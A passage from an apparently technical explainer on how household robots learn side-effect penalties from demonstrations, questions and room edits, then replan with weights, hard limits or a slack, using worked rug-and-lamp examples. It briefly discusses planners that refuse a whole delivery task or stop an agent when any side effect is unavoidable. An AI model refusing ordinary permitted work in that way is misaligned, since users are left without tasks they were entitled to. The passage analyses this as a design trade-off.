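On another task the damage is worse. Pushing the box along row 3 from column 2 to column 9 takes 7 moves over bare floor and harms nothing, but its predicted penalty is 25. With a slack of 2, the robot can instead take a detour that pushes the box over three cells of the rug. The detour takes 9 moves and has a predicted penalty of 21, so the robot chooses it and dirties the rug.

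A random forest cannot split on a feature that never varies, so it would predict 3.6 for every surface. The robot would still cross, as it did when the model's only input was whether the robot was pushing the box.

Using the surface *the action would push the box onto*, as in the earlier example, fixes this, because the three mismatches at the rug's western edge then count as samples of rug. It works only if the person has been in the right place. If the route turns north at the start and comes south only in the last column, all the mismatches are over bare floor, and the rug again has no sample.

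Adding features also creates more combinations that the demonstrations can miss. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and nearly all of them will be missing from any realistic set of recordings.

### Two games with hidden dangers

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of coverage by testing how well different kinds of feedback revealed agents' blind spots. They trained the agents in a simple version of a game, then moved them to a version with a danger the agents could not see. A program trained on the second version took the place of the human expert.

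In *Catcher*, a fruit falls straight down and the agent moves a paddle left or right beneath it. During training, the agent received more reward the closer it was to the fruit. In the second version, some fruits on the right-hand side were bad. The agent received more reward for keeping away from these and lost 100 points for being directly under one. The agent's state included the positions of the paddle and fruit but not the type of fruit.

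The table shows how well the blind-spot model did on states absent from its feedback. The F1 score is 1 if the model flags every blind spot and nothing else, and close to 0 if it misses most of them or raises mostly false alarms. A strict expert accepts only the best action, and a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Action mismatches in randomly chosen states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
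| Action mismatches in demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with a review of each mismatch | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections, where the expert watches and stops the agent | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The first two rows use the same labelling rule, so the main difference between them is where the labels come from. A good player moves away from bad fruits at once, so its demonstrations contain many states far from bad fruits and few close to them. The agent treats every fruit as good, so it heads straight for these rarely covered states. Scores also fell on the states that the feedback did contain, from 0.997 to 0.487 with the strict expert, so the unbalanced data evidently made the pooling of noisy labels less accurate too.

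The same demonstrations were more useful once the agent played. It followed its old policy and asked the expert what to do whenever the model flagged a blind spot. With a lenient expert, an agent trained on unreviewed mismatches got more reward than one that never asked, despite its low F1 score. States far from the bad fruit had been marked as mismatches, so the agent asked for help there, and the expert sent it away before it reached the area without data. Reviewing the mismatches removed this protection because the distant states were no longer marked, as in the rug example.

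The demonstrations marked the states leading to the danger without revealing the danger itself. The layout of the game probably helped. The paddle moves along a line, so if it starts some distance from the fruit, it has to pass through the marked states to get under the fruit. A robot in a room, however, can reach the rug from several sides. Demonstrations that mark only the western edge don't penalize an approach from the south unless the penalty carries over through features.

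The other game was a version of *Flappy Bird*, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. In training, the bird earned a small bonus for flying high. In the second version, some pipes were made of copper, and the bird lost 100 points for flying high near them. It could not see what a pipe was made of.

With a strict expert, the average score was −319 if the agent never asked for help and 13 if it always asked. Training on mismatches from demonstrations raised the score to −198, a little over a third of the possible improvement, and the agent asked for help in 20 per cent of states. Training on corrections raised it to −147 with about as many questions. With a lenient expert, demonstrations again achieved somewhat over a third of the possible improvement, with questions in 23 per cent of states, while corrections gave −125 with questions in only 14 per cent. Demonstrations therefore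 helped the agent avoid some of the danger in this game but left it far from safe. In their 2020 extension, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a limited number of corrections to the demonstrations to make the data more varied.

### What to assume about a surface nobody has crossed

Some gaps in the demonstrations will remain, and the planner needs a penalty value for them. If the designer doesn't set one, the software uses a default, usually zero.

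**Assuming that whatever the demonstrations do not cover is safe** lets the robot keep its short routes and work in rooms that look nothing like the recorded one. However, the robot will push the box into the first lamp in its way. This may be acceptable where the worst outcome is a scuff mark and somebody will notice it.

**Assume it is harmful.** Luo and colleagues reason that a state close to the recorded ones but absent from them is probably worse, since otherwise the expert would have used it. They give such a state $s$ the value

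$$V(s) = V(\bar s) - \lambda\, \lVert s - \bar s\rVert$$

where $\bar s$ is the nearest recorded state and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. A robot that drifts off course then heads back. On three simulated robot tasks, this worked better than plain behaviour cloning. Yue and colleagues likewise argue that a robot in an unfamiliar state does better to return to a recorded one than to act at random, and their method, which builds on this idea, outperformed its rivals on 20 of 21 benchmarks.

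These results concern completing the task, and the argument for them is weaker for side effects. An expert may leave out a state because it lies off the efficient route, in which case visiting it would be slow but not harmful. In the room, the rule would keep the robot on the recorded paths, including the 18-move one, and lose the main advantage over imitation. The rule also assumes that small errors are reversible. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm cannot deal with a robot that has fallen off a cliff, and returning to the bare floor does not undo the damage if the robot has already dirtied the rug.

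**Plan for the worst reward that fits the data.** Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, first work out which rewards are compatible with the expert's behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$ between −1 and 1. A policy's feature total $\mu$ counts how much of each feature it meets, with later steps counting for less. The weights are consistent with the data if the expert's total $\mu_E$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible:

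$$w \cdot \mu_E \;\geq\; w \cdot \mu - \epsilon \quad \text{for every achievable } \mu$$

The agent then chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable consistent weights,

$$\max_{\mu}\; \min_{w \text{ consistent}}\; w \cdot \mu$$

This can lead the agent to take a different route from the expert's. In an example by Huang and colleagues, the expert's route earns 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. If $\epsilon$ is 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, and the agent takes the second route because it guarantees 90.

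In the main test, an expert acted in a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a grid of 50 by 50 cells that also contained a fifth type. It avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. No policy could reach the fifth type in the small grid, so under the formula the expert's behaviour places no limit on that type's weight, and the planner has to allow for a weight as low as −1.

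This drawback appears in their second test, where a cart balances a pole on a track with a blue block on one side and a yellow block on the other. The first expert had worked with only the blue block and kept away from it. The agent trained on this expert's data kept away from both blocks and stayed within a narrow range near the middle. A second expert had passed the yellow block without harm, and when that one demonstration was added, the agent used more of the track on that side. More runs by the first expert would not have had this effect, because the yellow block was absent from that expert's setting.

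Worst-case planning also fails to distinguish a nuisance from a disaster. If someone walks around a rug, her route shows that the rug's weight is low enough to justify the detour, but it doesn't rule out a weight of −1. The planner therefore gives the rug the same weight as a surface nobody has ever seen, unless it has separate evidence of severity, such as the signs of care that Hanslope and Aitchison use.

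### Between the average and the worst case

Worst-case planning ignores how likely the worst case is. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already proposed a probabilistic approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the training situations the designer had in mind, infer which true rewards could explain it, and plan cautiously where a new type of terrain leaves the true reward uncertain.

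Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose how cautious the plan should be. They draw many possible rewards $R$ from a probability distribution that fits the demonstrations, and pick the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\psi$ measures how well the policy does under $R$, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for the most cautious plan to 1 for the plan with the best average. CVaR is the *conditional value at risk*. For $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average result over the worst 5 per cent of the possible rewards.

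Suppose a robot meets a kind of floor that no recording shows, and going around it takes 8 extra moves. If the floor is fragile, crossing it does damage worth 50 moves. For each rule, the table gives the penalty for crossing, in moves, and the robot's decision.

| Rule | 10% chance that the floor is fragile | 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Assume safe | 0, crosses | 0, crosses |
| Assume harmful, with a fixed penalty of 10 | 10, goes around | 10, goes around |
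| Average ($\lambda = 1$) | 5, crosses | 0.25, crosses |
| Worst 5 per cent of cases ($\lambda = 0$) | 50, goes around | 5, crosses |
| Worst case | 50, goes around | 50, goes around |

Brown and colleagues tested their method on a grid with white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to the white cells, and the recording did not show the shortest route from the top right corner to the exit, which went through red cells. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent took that route.

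With $\lambda = 0$, the behaviour depended on the measure $\psi$. When $\psi$ was the agent's total reward, even the most cautious plan crossed a red cell, because white cells might also reduce the reward and the short cut crosses fewer of them. When $\psi$ was the agent's reward minus the demonstrator's, the most cautious plan avoided red cells. The second measure is better for preventing side effects, because under it a plan is risky if it could turn out worse than what the demonstrator did.

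The method needs a probability for each possible reward, which for complex robots usually means solving the planning problem repeatedly. Someone also has to choose $\lambda$, and the right choice depends on the application. Brown and colleagues argue that a car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar floor pattern needs less caution. They also warn that a car that plans only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway.

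All the cautious rules apply only if the robot can tell that something is new. If its state has no entry for lamps, the cell with the lamp looks like bare floor, and the robot crosses it with full confidence under every rule in the table.

### Checks before relying on the recordings

A designer can run all of the following checks before the robot moves, and most of them need only the recordings and a planner.

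1. **Compare the room with the feature list.** Walk through the places where the robot will work and write down what it could damage. Anything without a feature will be invisible to the later checks. The method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues that searches demonstrations for missing features can help, but only with things that people visibly reacted to.

2. **Count samples by the effect of the robot's action.** For the 14-step recording, the robot's own moves lead onto bare floor 11 times, onto the rug 3 times, and onto or beside anything else never. A zero means that the penalty for that effect is a guess by the model.

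3. **Hold out one recording at a time.** Count how many contain a feature combination that no other recording has. If 6 out of 20 do, roughly 30 per cent of future runs by the same people will probably contain something new too, and it is worth collecting more. If the recordings come from only a few people, hold out one person at a time instead.

4. **Work out whether an empty place is empty by chance.** Use the formula $(1-p)^n$ again, but take $p$ from a planner that cares only about the task. If 60 per cent of its routes cross the rug and 5 per cent pass through a corner, as in the constraint-inference example, five recordings would all miss the rug by chance 1 per cent of the time and the corner 77 per cent of the time. Only the rug is then a place that people are probably avoiding. Where the planner hardly ever goes, only a different task will produce data.

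5. **Plan with the learned penalty and list the steps that have no data.** On the task along row −1, this brings up the floor beside the lamp, which neither the recordings nor the primary policy's route would have pointed to. Any change to the penalty can change the route, so the list has to be made afresh each time.

6. **Plan twice, with opposite assumptions.** Give everything unseen a penalty of zero, then give it the maximum. If both plans take the same route, the gap makes no difference to this task. On the task along row −1 with a slack of 8, the first plan goes south past the lamp in 13 moves and the second goes north in 17. Whether the floor beside the lamp is safe decides between them, so that is the question to put to a person first.

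## Asking people about the states that demonstrations miss

Anyone who lives in the house could tell the robot whether the 13-move route past the floor lamp is safe or whether it should take the 17-move route north of the rug. People will answer only a limited number of questions, and some answers are more informative than others, so the robot has to decide which states to ask about and what form the questions should take.

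### Approval, corrections and ranking

In *approval*, the robot picks an action in some state and a person accepts or rejects it. In *corrections*, the robot carries out its primary policy while the person watches. When the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the robot and give it an acceptable one. In *ranking*, the robot offers two actions in the same state and the person picks the safer one.

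Anand and Saisubramanian add their single-action variant of demo-action mismatch. Because the robot chooses the states, it can stop beside the lamp and ask the person what she would do from there.

The table shows what the robot records after one answer at (2,0), the cell just west of the rug. Only moving east from that cell does damage.

| Question | Her answer | Acceptable | Unacceptable | False alarms |
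|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of east | No | – | East | 0 |
| Correction of east | North | North | East, south, west | 2 |
| Ranking of east and north | North | North | East | 0 |
| Ranking of north and south | Either | One of them | The other | 1 |
| Single demonstrated action | North | – | East | 0 |

Approval takes little effort and adds no false alarms, but each answer covers only one action. The room has 90 cells with four moves each, and 60 of these 360 moves end on the rug. If the robot picks its questions at random, five out of six on average will be about moves that end elsewhere. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that people may also find it hard to judge an action in isolation, because it doesn't show them how the robot behaves overall.

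A correction labels all four actions at once, because the robot treats every action except the one the person gives as unacceptable. This rule causes the two false alarms in the table. It causes a different error in states where every action does damage, because the person gives the least harmful action and the robot records it as harmless. The main drawback of corrections is the time they take, since the person has to watch the robot even while it does nothing wrong.

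Ranking makes a person choose between two actions, and the robot labels one harmful and the other acceptable even when they are equally safe or equally harmful. Of the six possible pairs of moves at (2,0), three include the harmful move east and produce correct labels. The other three compare two harmless moves, so the robot wrongly labels one of them harmful. On open floor, every comparison produces this error. If both actions are harmful, the robot labels one of them acceptable.

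These errors come from turning a comparison into two separate judgments. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) instead follows Jeon and colleagues in modeling each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a ranking, the options are the two trajectories being compared. In a correction, they are all the changes the person could have made to the robot's trajectory. If the two moves in a ranking are equally good, an approximately rational person picks each of them half the time, so the robot learns nothing about either move from her choice and isn't misled by it.

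The 2024 version of Anand and Saisubramanian's paper also includes a format that requires no explicit answer. The robot records where a person is looking and labels an action acceptable if its outcome matches the average direction of her gaze. This might work for someone who looks where she wants to go, but someone who watches a vase because she is worried about it would teach the robot to move towards the vase.

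### Asking during the task

A robot can also ask at run time, stopping wherever its model predicts that its next action would be an error. The agents of Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this in the two games with hidden dangers. Suppose the next action is harmful with probability $p$, the harm is as bad as $L$ extra moves, and a question is as much of a nuisance as $c$ extra moves. If the answer is reliable and a safe alternative costs nothing, the robot should ask when

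$$p\,L > c$$

If a dirty rug is as bad as 10 moves and asking a question is as bad as 2, the robot should ask whenever the probability of dirtying the rug is above 20 per cent.

Asking at run time has the advantage that the person can see the real state, including whether the rug is rolled up that day.

The answer may come too late. Suppose the lamp stands at (4,−4) and the robot takes the southern route on the task along row −1. It reaches (3,−3) after 5 moves, asks whether it may go on past the lamp, and is told no. It has to go back around the rug to the north, which takes another 18 moves. The total of 23 is more than a slack of 8 allows. If the robot had asked before it set off, it could have finished in 17 moves, which is within the slack.

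Zhang, Durfee and Singh, as summarised by Saisubramanian and colleagues, proposed an agent that asks people in advance, but only when necessary. The agent starts with a list of features that people may not want it to change, and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds one, it carries out the plan without asking. Otherwise, it asks which features it may change, choosing its questions to limit its possible regret. A later version works out whether side effects are unavoidable, and stops the agent if they are. That version suits a robot that must never do damage, but it suits the household robot less well, because the robot would refuse to deliver anything in a room with a wall-to-wall rug.

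### Choosing which states to ask about

*Adaptive feedback selection*, Anand and Saisubramanian's method, questions a person in rounds and uses the answers from each round to choose the next questions. It needs a model of the person that gives a cost $C(f)$ for each format $f$ and a probability $\psi(f)$ that she will answer a question in that format. The method assumes that this probability is the same in every state and constant over time.

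The robot first groups states with similar features into clusters, which in the room might be bare floor, rug, and floor beside the lamp. The number of useful clusters cannot exceed the number of feature combinations, and in the 2024 tests more clusters generally gave better results. Clustering helps the robot find rare kinds of places. If only three of the 90 cells are beside the lamp and the robot picks 12 cells at random, it has a 65 per cent chance of missing all three. With clusters, it picks at least one of the three in every round, as long as the lamp is among its features.

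The robot then measures how wrong its predictions were in each cluster. In each state $s$, it counts what share of the actions the feedback labels as harmless, mild or severe. These shares form a distribution $\hat p_t(l \mid s)$ over the three labels $l$. The robot does the same with the labels that its model predicted before the latest answers, which gives $\hat q_{t-1}(l \mid s)$. The gap for cluster $k$ is the average KL divergence between the two over the states $\Omega_k$ that it asked about:

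$$IG(k) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s \in \Omega_k}\sum_{l} \hat p_t(l \mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat p_t(l \mid s)}{\hat q_{t-1}(l \mid s)}$$

The predictions the model made before retraining are the right ones to use, because a comparison with the retrained model would only show how well it had learned the new answers.

Suppose the robot predicted that all four moves at (2,0) were harmless, and the person then labelled east as severe. The predicted shares are (1, 0, 0) and the shares in the feedback are (0.75, 0, 0.25). The gap is infinite because the predicted probability of severe harm is zero. A program therefore has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the gap depends on the number chosen. It is about 0.6 nats with 0.01 and about 1.2 nats with 0.001.

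The shares also don't record *which* action is harmful. If the model predicts that north is the severe move and the person says it is east, both distributions are (0.75, 0, 0.25) and the gap is zero. The robot would have no reason to ask about this state again, although it would move onto the rug if it followed its model. Comparing the labels action by action would reveal the error.

Finally, the robot divides the next round of questions among the clusters in proportion to their gaps. With gaps of 0.05 for bare floor, 0.30 for the rug and 0.65 for the floor beside the lamp, the shares of 12 questions are 0.6, 3.6 and 7.8. The robot rounds these down but gives every cluster at least one question, which makes 1, 3 and 7. It gives the remaining question to the cluster with the largest gap, so it asks about eight states beside the lamp, or all of them if there are fewer than eight. It picks the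 states within each cluster at random.

### Choosing how to ask

The robot then chooses one format for the whole round. In the 2024 version, Anand and Saisubramanian choose the format with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

where $t$ is the number of the round, $n_f$ is how often the person has answered in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. $V_f$ is the average divergence between the feedback and the model after the last round in which she answered in that format.

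Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain and describe the chosen format as the most informative one, but this formula divides by $V_f$. Suppose approval has a $V_f$ of 0.1, a cost of 1 and a 90 per cent chance of an answer, while corrections have a $V_f$ of 0.8, a cost of 3 and a 60 per cent chance. If the robot has used both equally often, only the first term differs between them. It is 9 for approval and 0.25 for corrections, so the robot asks for approval. If the formula multiplied by $V_f$ instead, the values would be 0.09 and 0.16, and the robot would ask for corrections.

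One possible reason to divide by $V_f$ is that the robot calculates it after retraining, so a large value may mean that the model failed to learn from the answers. But $V_f$ starts at zero, which leaves the first score undefined. The 2026 journal version has the same terms and much the same description, so anyone building on the method should check the formula against the code.

After the person answers, the robot updates its labels, retrains a random forest on them and starts the next round. It stops when its question budget runs out or, in the 2026 version, when the gap between feedback and model is small enough. The 2026 version initially fills the feedback table with random labels, whereas the earlier one marked every action as safe. With those earlier labels, the new rule would stop the robot before it asked any questions, because the feedback and the model would already agree perfectly.

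### Four simulated tasks

The 2024 tests covered four tasks. In *navigation*, a robot crosses a city, where driving on grass is a mild side effect and driving on grass with puddles is a severe one. In *vase*, breaking a vase is mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor. No route avoids all damage in either task. In *push*, a robot moves a box through hazard zones and can prevent damage by wrapping the box first, which takes one move. In the fourth task, the Atari game *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. This task used recordings of people's play and eye movements. The journal version keeps the first three tasks. In those three, a program simulated the person and chose only among safe actions, so the tests did not include human mistakes.

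When the robot used only one format, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest answers. Demo-action mismatch required less guidance but did worse. Approval needed many answers, and both approval and ranking worked much better combined with corrections. The robot did better using demo-action mismatch before corrections in the push task, but after them in the vase task. The main argument for letting the robot adapt is that a designer can seldom know the best order in advance.

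The adaptive method caused about as much damage as the best alternatives, or less, but it raised the average cost of completing the tasks. The table gives this cost for each task in the journal version, with a budget of 400. "Rationality model" is a rival method that chooses formats by estimating how rational the person is. The last row shows a robot that knows all the penalties from the start.

| Robot | Navigation | Vase | Push |
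|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing about side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Rationality model | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows all the penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method does not substantially affect task performance. That is reasonable for the push task, where the cost was 21 per cent higher than for the robot that learned nothing. In navigation, it was 79 per cent higher than for that robot and 26 per cent higher than for the robot that knew everything, so some of the extra cost was unnecessary. The 2024 version reports costs of 49.2, 63.0 and 46.2 for the adaptive method on the same three tasks, with the other rows unchanged, so the cost evidently depends on details of the procedure.

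### Thirty people and a robot arm

The journal version adds a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. Hitting a fragile obstacle was a mild side effect when the arm carried the toy and a severe one when it carried the box. Each person taught the robot in four ways and then watched what it had learned.

| How the robot asked | Average penalty | Standard error | Workload (1 to 7) |
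|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Rationality model | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, only demo-action mismatch | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

The penalty was nearly three times as high with demo-action mismatch alone as with the full method. Missing coverage is unlikely to explain this, since the robot chose the states in both conditions. The format's false alarms and single level of severity are more likely causes.

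Choosing the states well mattered about as much as varying the format. The evidence that the adaptive method beats the rationality model is much weaker, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of the method's result.

The study also measured how demanding people found each format. They rated the workload at 2.11 for approval, where they clicked yes or no after watching a simulated move, and 2.62 for demonstrations, where they guided the arm by hand. This was the only significant difference between formats. Among the four ways of teaching, workload differed significantly only between random states and the rationality model. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the full method reduces damage than that it saves effort.

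### Evidence in the room itself

Some evidence about missing states requires no questions at all. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, which infers preferences from the way people left a room, considers every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$ and adds up the probabilities:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\xi \mid r)$$

A reward $r$ becomes more plausible if people who held it would probably have left the room as it is.

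The room reflects everything people have done there, including tasks that nobody recorded, so it provides evidence that the recordings of box deliveries lack. Suppose someone has vacuumed around the lamp every week for 50 weeks, and that each time a careless person would have a 5 per cent chance of knocking it over, while a careful person would have none. The lamp would still be standing after 50 weeks with a careless person with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent. An intact lamp is therefore about 13 times as likely if the person was careful as if she was careless.

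The robot has to assume how long people have been living in the room and what they do there. If the lamp arrived yesterday, the fact that it is still standing is hardly evidence. The same is true if nobody goes near it, as with the vase that Alice never passed.

Adding up every possible past is practical only in small grid worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained models that work backwards from the observed state to estimate which actions and earlier states led to it. They used these models to infer skills from single states of simulated robots with continuous movements.

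### Changing the room instead of the robot's route

Someone who sees the robot heading for the rug could roll the rug up. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. The robot shares sample routes, and a person works out what those routes would damage and rearranges the room. This can prevent side effects that would otherwise be unavoidable, and it works with robots that can't learn. But the robot learns nothing from it, so the person has to roll up the rug again the next time.

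*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses the changes a person makes to a robot's surroundings as training data. The method addresses an ambiguity in physical corrections. A person who pulls a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot can't tell which of these she wanted. In this method, the robot repeats the same movement while the person changes the scene until she finds the movement acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the laptop's position must be the reason she now accepts the movement.

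They build on an earlier method in which a person moves the robot from a place where something is clearly wrong to a place where it isn't, and a neural network learns a feature whose value falls along the way. Ngui and colleagues let the person move the objects as well. In one of their models, a network $g_\theta$ scores the relation $r_o$ between the robot's hand and each object $o$, including their distance and whether the object is fragile, open or hot. The model combines the scores into one value:

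$$\phi_\theta = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_o e^{\,g_\theta(r_o)/\tau}\Big)$$

With a small $\tau$, the object with the highest score largely determines the result. The *softplus* function keeps the value positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left has the same effect on the laptop's score as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right, but moving the hand also changes its position relative to every other object.

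In one test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When Ngui and colleagues trained the models on movements of the robot alone, none learned that the laptop was the problem, and all penalised the area around both objects. When the edits moved the laptop away, the model above learned a penalty close to the true one. Two versions of a more flexible model, which also considers relations between objects, penalised too wide an area. They did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

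The person could watch a replay of the southern route and slide the floor lamp along the wall until she is comfortable with the robot passing. From this edit, the robot would learn that the lamp worried her. If she stops as soon as she is satisfied, the lamp's final distance from the route could also show how much clearance she wants, though Ngui and colleagues have not tested this kind of edit. They also made all the edits themselves, whereas someone at home might move the lamp a long way to be safe, or straighten the rug too, and the robot would treat the rug as part of her answer.

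## Replanning the task with the learned penalty

Once the robot can predict how much damage each action does, it has to decide how many extra moves to accept to keep the rug clean. The direct route takes 10 moves and pushes onto the rug three times, at a penalty of 10 per push, for 30 points of damage. The route north of the rug takes 14 moves and does no damage. A planner can minimize the sum of moves and damage, set a limit on the damage, or put the task first and reduce the damage as far as it can within an allowed number of extra moves, called the slack.

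### A weight, a limit or an order

A *weighted sum* combines the task reward $R$ and the penalty $R_N$ into a single reward:

$$R(s,a) - w\,R_N(s,a)$$

With $w = 1$, the direct route totals 10 + 30 = 40 and the detour totals 14, so the robot goes around. It does so for any weight above 4/30 (about 0.13). Any ordinary planner can solve this problem. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, say that a weighted sum suits cases where the exact trade-off is known beforehand. But few people could say how many extra moves avoiding a stain is worth, and the sum doesn't cap the delay. With $w = 1$, the robot would accept almost 30 extra moves to avoid this rug and almost 60 to avoid one twice as wide.

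A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose another room has a direct route with 10 moves and 30 points of damage, a route over a cheap mat with 14 moves and 15 points, and a clean route with 16 moves. The mat route scores better than the direct route only if $w$ is at least 0.27, and better than the clean route only if $w$ is at most 0.13, so no weight makes the robot choose it. A user who can spare 4 extra moves but not 6 might well prefer the mat route.

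Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a weighted sum, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and choosing 0.8. When the penalty was learned from answers to random questions, the weighted sum did badly however many questions the agent asked. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes matched an agent that knew every penalty. The weighted sum was apparently more sensitive to errors in the penalty, though the researchers had to adapt it to their setting.

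A *hard constraint* limits the damage, and the robot does the task as well as it can within that limit. If $C_\pi$ is the expected number of moves under policy $\pi$ and $D_\pi$ is the expected damage, the robot minimises $C_\pi$ subject to $D_\pi \leq d$. A limit of zero suits harm that nobody would ever accept. But the designer has to know a reasonable limit in advance, and if it is too tight, no policy satisfies it. False alarms also do more harm under a ban than under a penalty, because wrongly forbidding one doorway can make the task impossible.

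The third formulation gives the objectives an order. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call it a *lexicographic* Markov decision process, because it compares policies as a dictionary compares words, by the first letter and then by the second. The robot finds the smallest possible expected number of moves $C^*$, then solves

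$$\min_\pi\; D_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\pi - C^* \leq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the slack. This is also a constrained problem, but the limit applies to the delay instead of the damage, and the robot works it out from its own best plan. The user only has to say how much extra time she will give up. The task always stays possible, because the primary policy is within any slack.

The table shows what each planner does when the clean route takes 4, 20 or 100 extra moves, or when there is none.

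| Planner | 4 extra moves | 20 extra moves | 100 extra moves | No clean route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 1$ | Goes around | Goes around | Crosses the rug | Crosses the rug |
| Hard constraint, no damage | Goes around | Goes around | Goes around | Refuses the task |
| Task first, slack of 4 | Goes around | Crosses the rug | Crosses the rug | Crosses the rug |

The order of the objectives can depend on the situation. In Wray and colleagues' driving example, a car puts travel time first while its driver is attentive, but allows 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, reducing the effort of driving comes first. A household robot could put protecting the rug first whenever the box is leaking paint. On road maps of ten cities, planning with such an order took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum.

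A strict order can express preferences that no single reward can. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences in a Markov decision process need a two-dimensional reward. It builds on a version of utility theory without the continuity axiom, which roughly requires that a small enough risk of something worse be acceptable for a chance of something better. Someone who would not risk one extra move for any number of clean rugs violates that axiom. Most households do not have such preferences, so the practical reason to use a strict order is more that a weight is hard to choose.

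### Calculating the slack

A user may not know how much slack a clean rug requires. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the minimum as follows:

1. Solve the task without considering side effects, and record the expected cost from the start.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect.
3. Solve the task again.
4. Take the difference between the two costs. If step 3 has no solution, the slack is infinite and the side effect is unavoidable.

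The experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, so a route of $n$ moves costs $20(1 - 0.95^n)$. The direct route costs 8.03 and the detour 10.25, which gives a slack of 2.22. The four extra moves add less than 4 to the cost because the discount gives later moves less weight. A smaller slack would not be enough, since the detour is the cheapest plan without a side effect.

This proof assumes that the damaging actions are known. With a learned penalty, the designer has to choose a cut-off above which the algorithm disables an action. In the earlier example, false alarms gave every push over bare floor a predicted penalty of 1.8. With a cut-off of zero, the robot can't push the box at all, and the algorithm wrongly reports that the side effect is unavoidable. A cut-off of 5 would disable only the pushes onto the rug. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the model fails to predict a penalty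 for pushes onto the rug, the algorithm returns a slack of zero, as if the direct route had no side effects.

The minimum slack for a clean route may also be a poor trade-off, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. If the first 4 extra moves prevent 27 points of damage and another 10 prevent only the last 3, the algorithm returns the slack for all 14 moves, and the robot uses all of it. A designer could plan with several slack values and show the user how much damage remains at each. Miura and colleagues describe a more general version of this approach, which computes every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives, but they warn that a very large set of policies may be hard to present.

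### A total allowance and an allowance per decision

The slack limits the loss over a whole run, but a planner chooses actions state by state. Wray and colleagues therefore convert the total into an allowance for each decision. Before it considers side effects, the robot keeps an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \;\leq\; (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected task reward for taking $a$ and then acting optimally for the task. A robot that loses $\eta$ at every decision loses $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma)$ in all, so an allowance of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ keeps the total within $\delta$.

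In the rug example, the allowance is 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11. At (2,1), one cell west of the rug and 7 moves from the goal, the person goes north. If the robot did the same, it would need 9 moves instead of 7, and the cost would rise from 6.03 to 7.40. This loss of 1.36 is more than twelve times the allowance, so the rule removes the move. Going north earlier barely helps, because every 14-move route around the rug includes two steps away from the goal, and each loses at least 1.17. The rule therefore excludes the detour, even though the detour's total loss exactly equals the slack.

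The same thing happens in any task that ends. Under the per-decision rule, the total loss can reach $\delta$ only if the robot loses the maximum at every decision forever, so it stays below $\delta$ if the task ends. The algorithm above sets $\delta$ to exactly the smallest loss of any clean policy, so whenever that loss is above zero, the rule excludes every clean policy.

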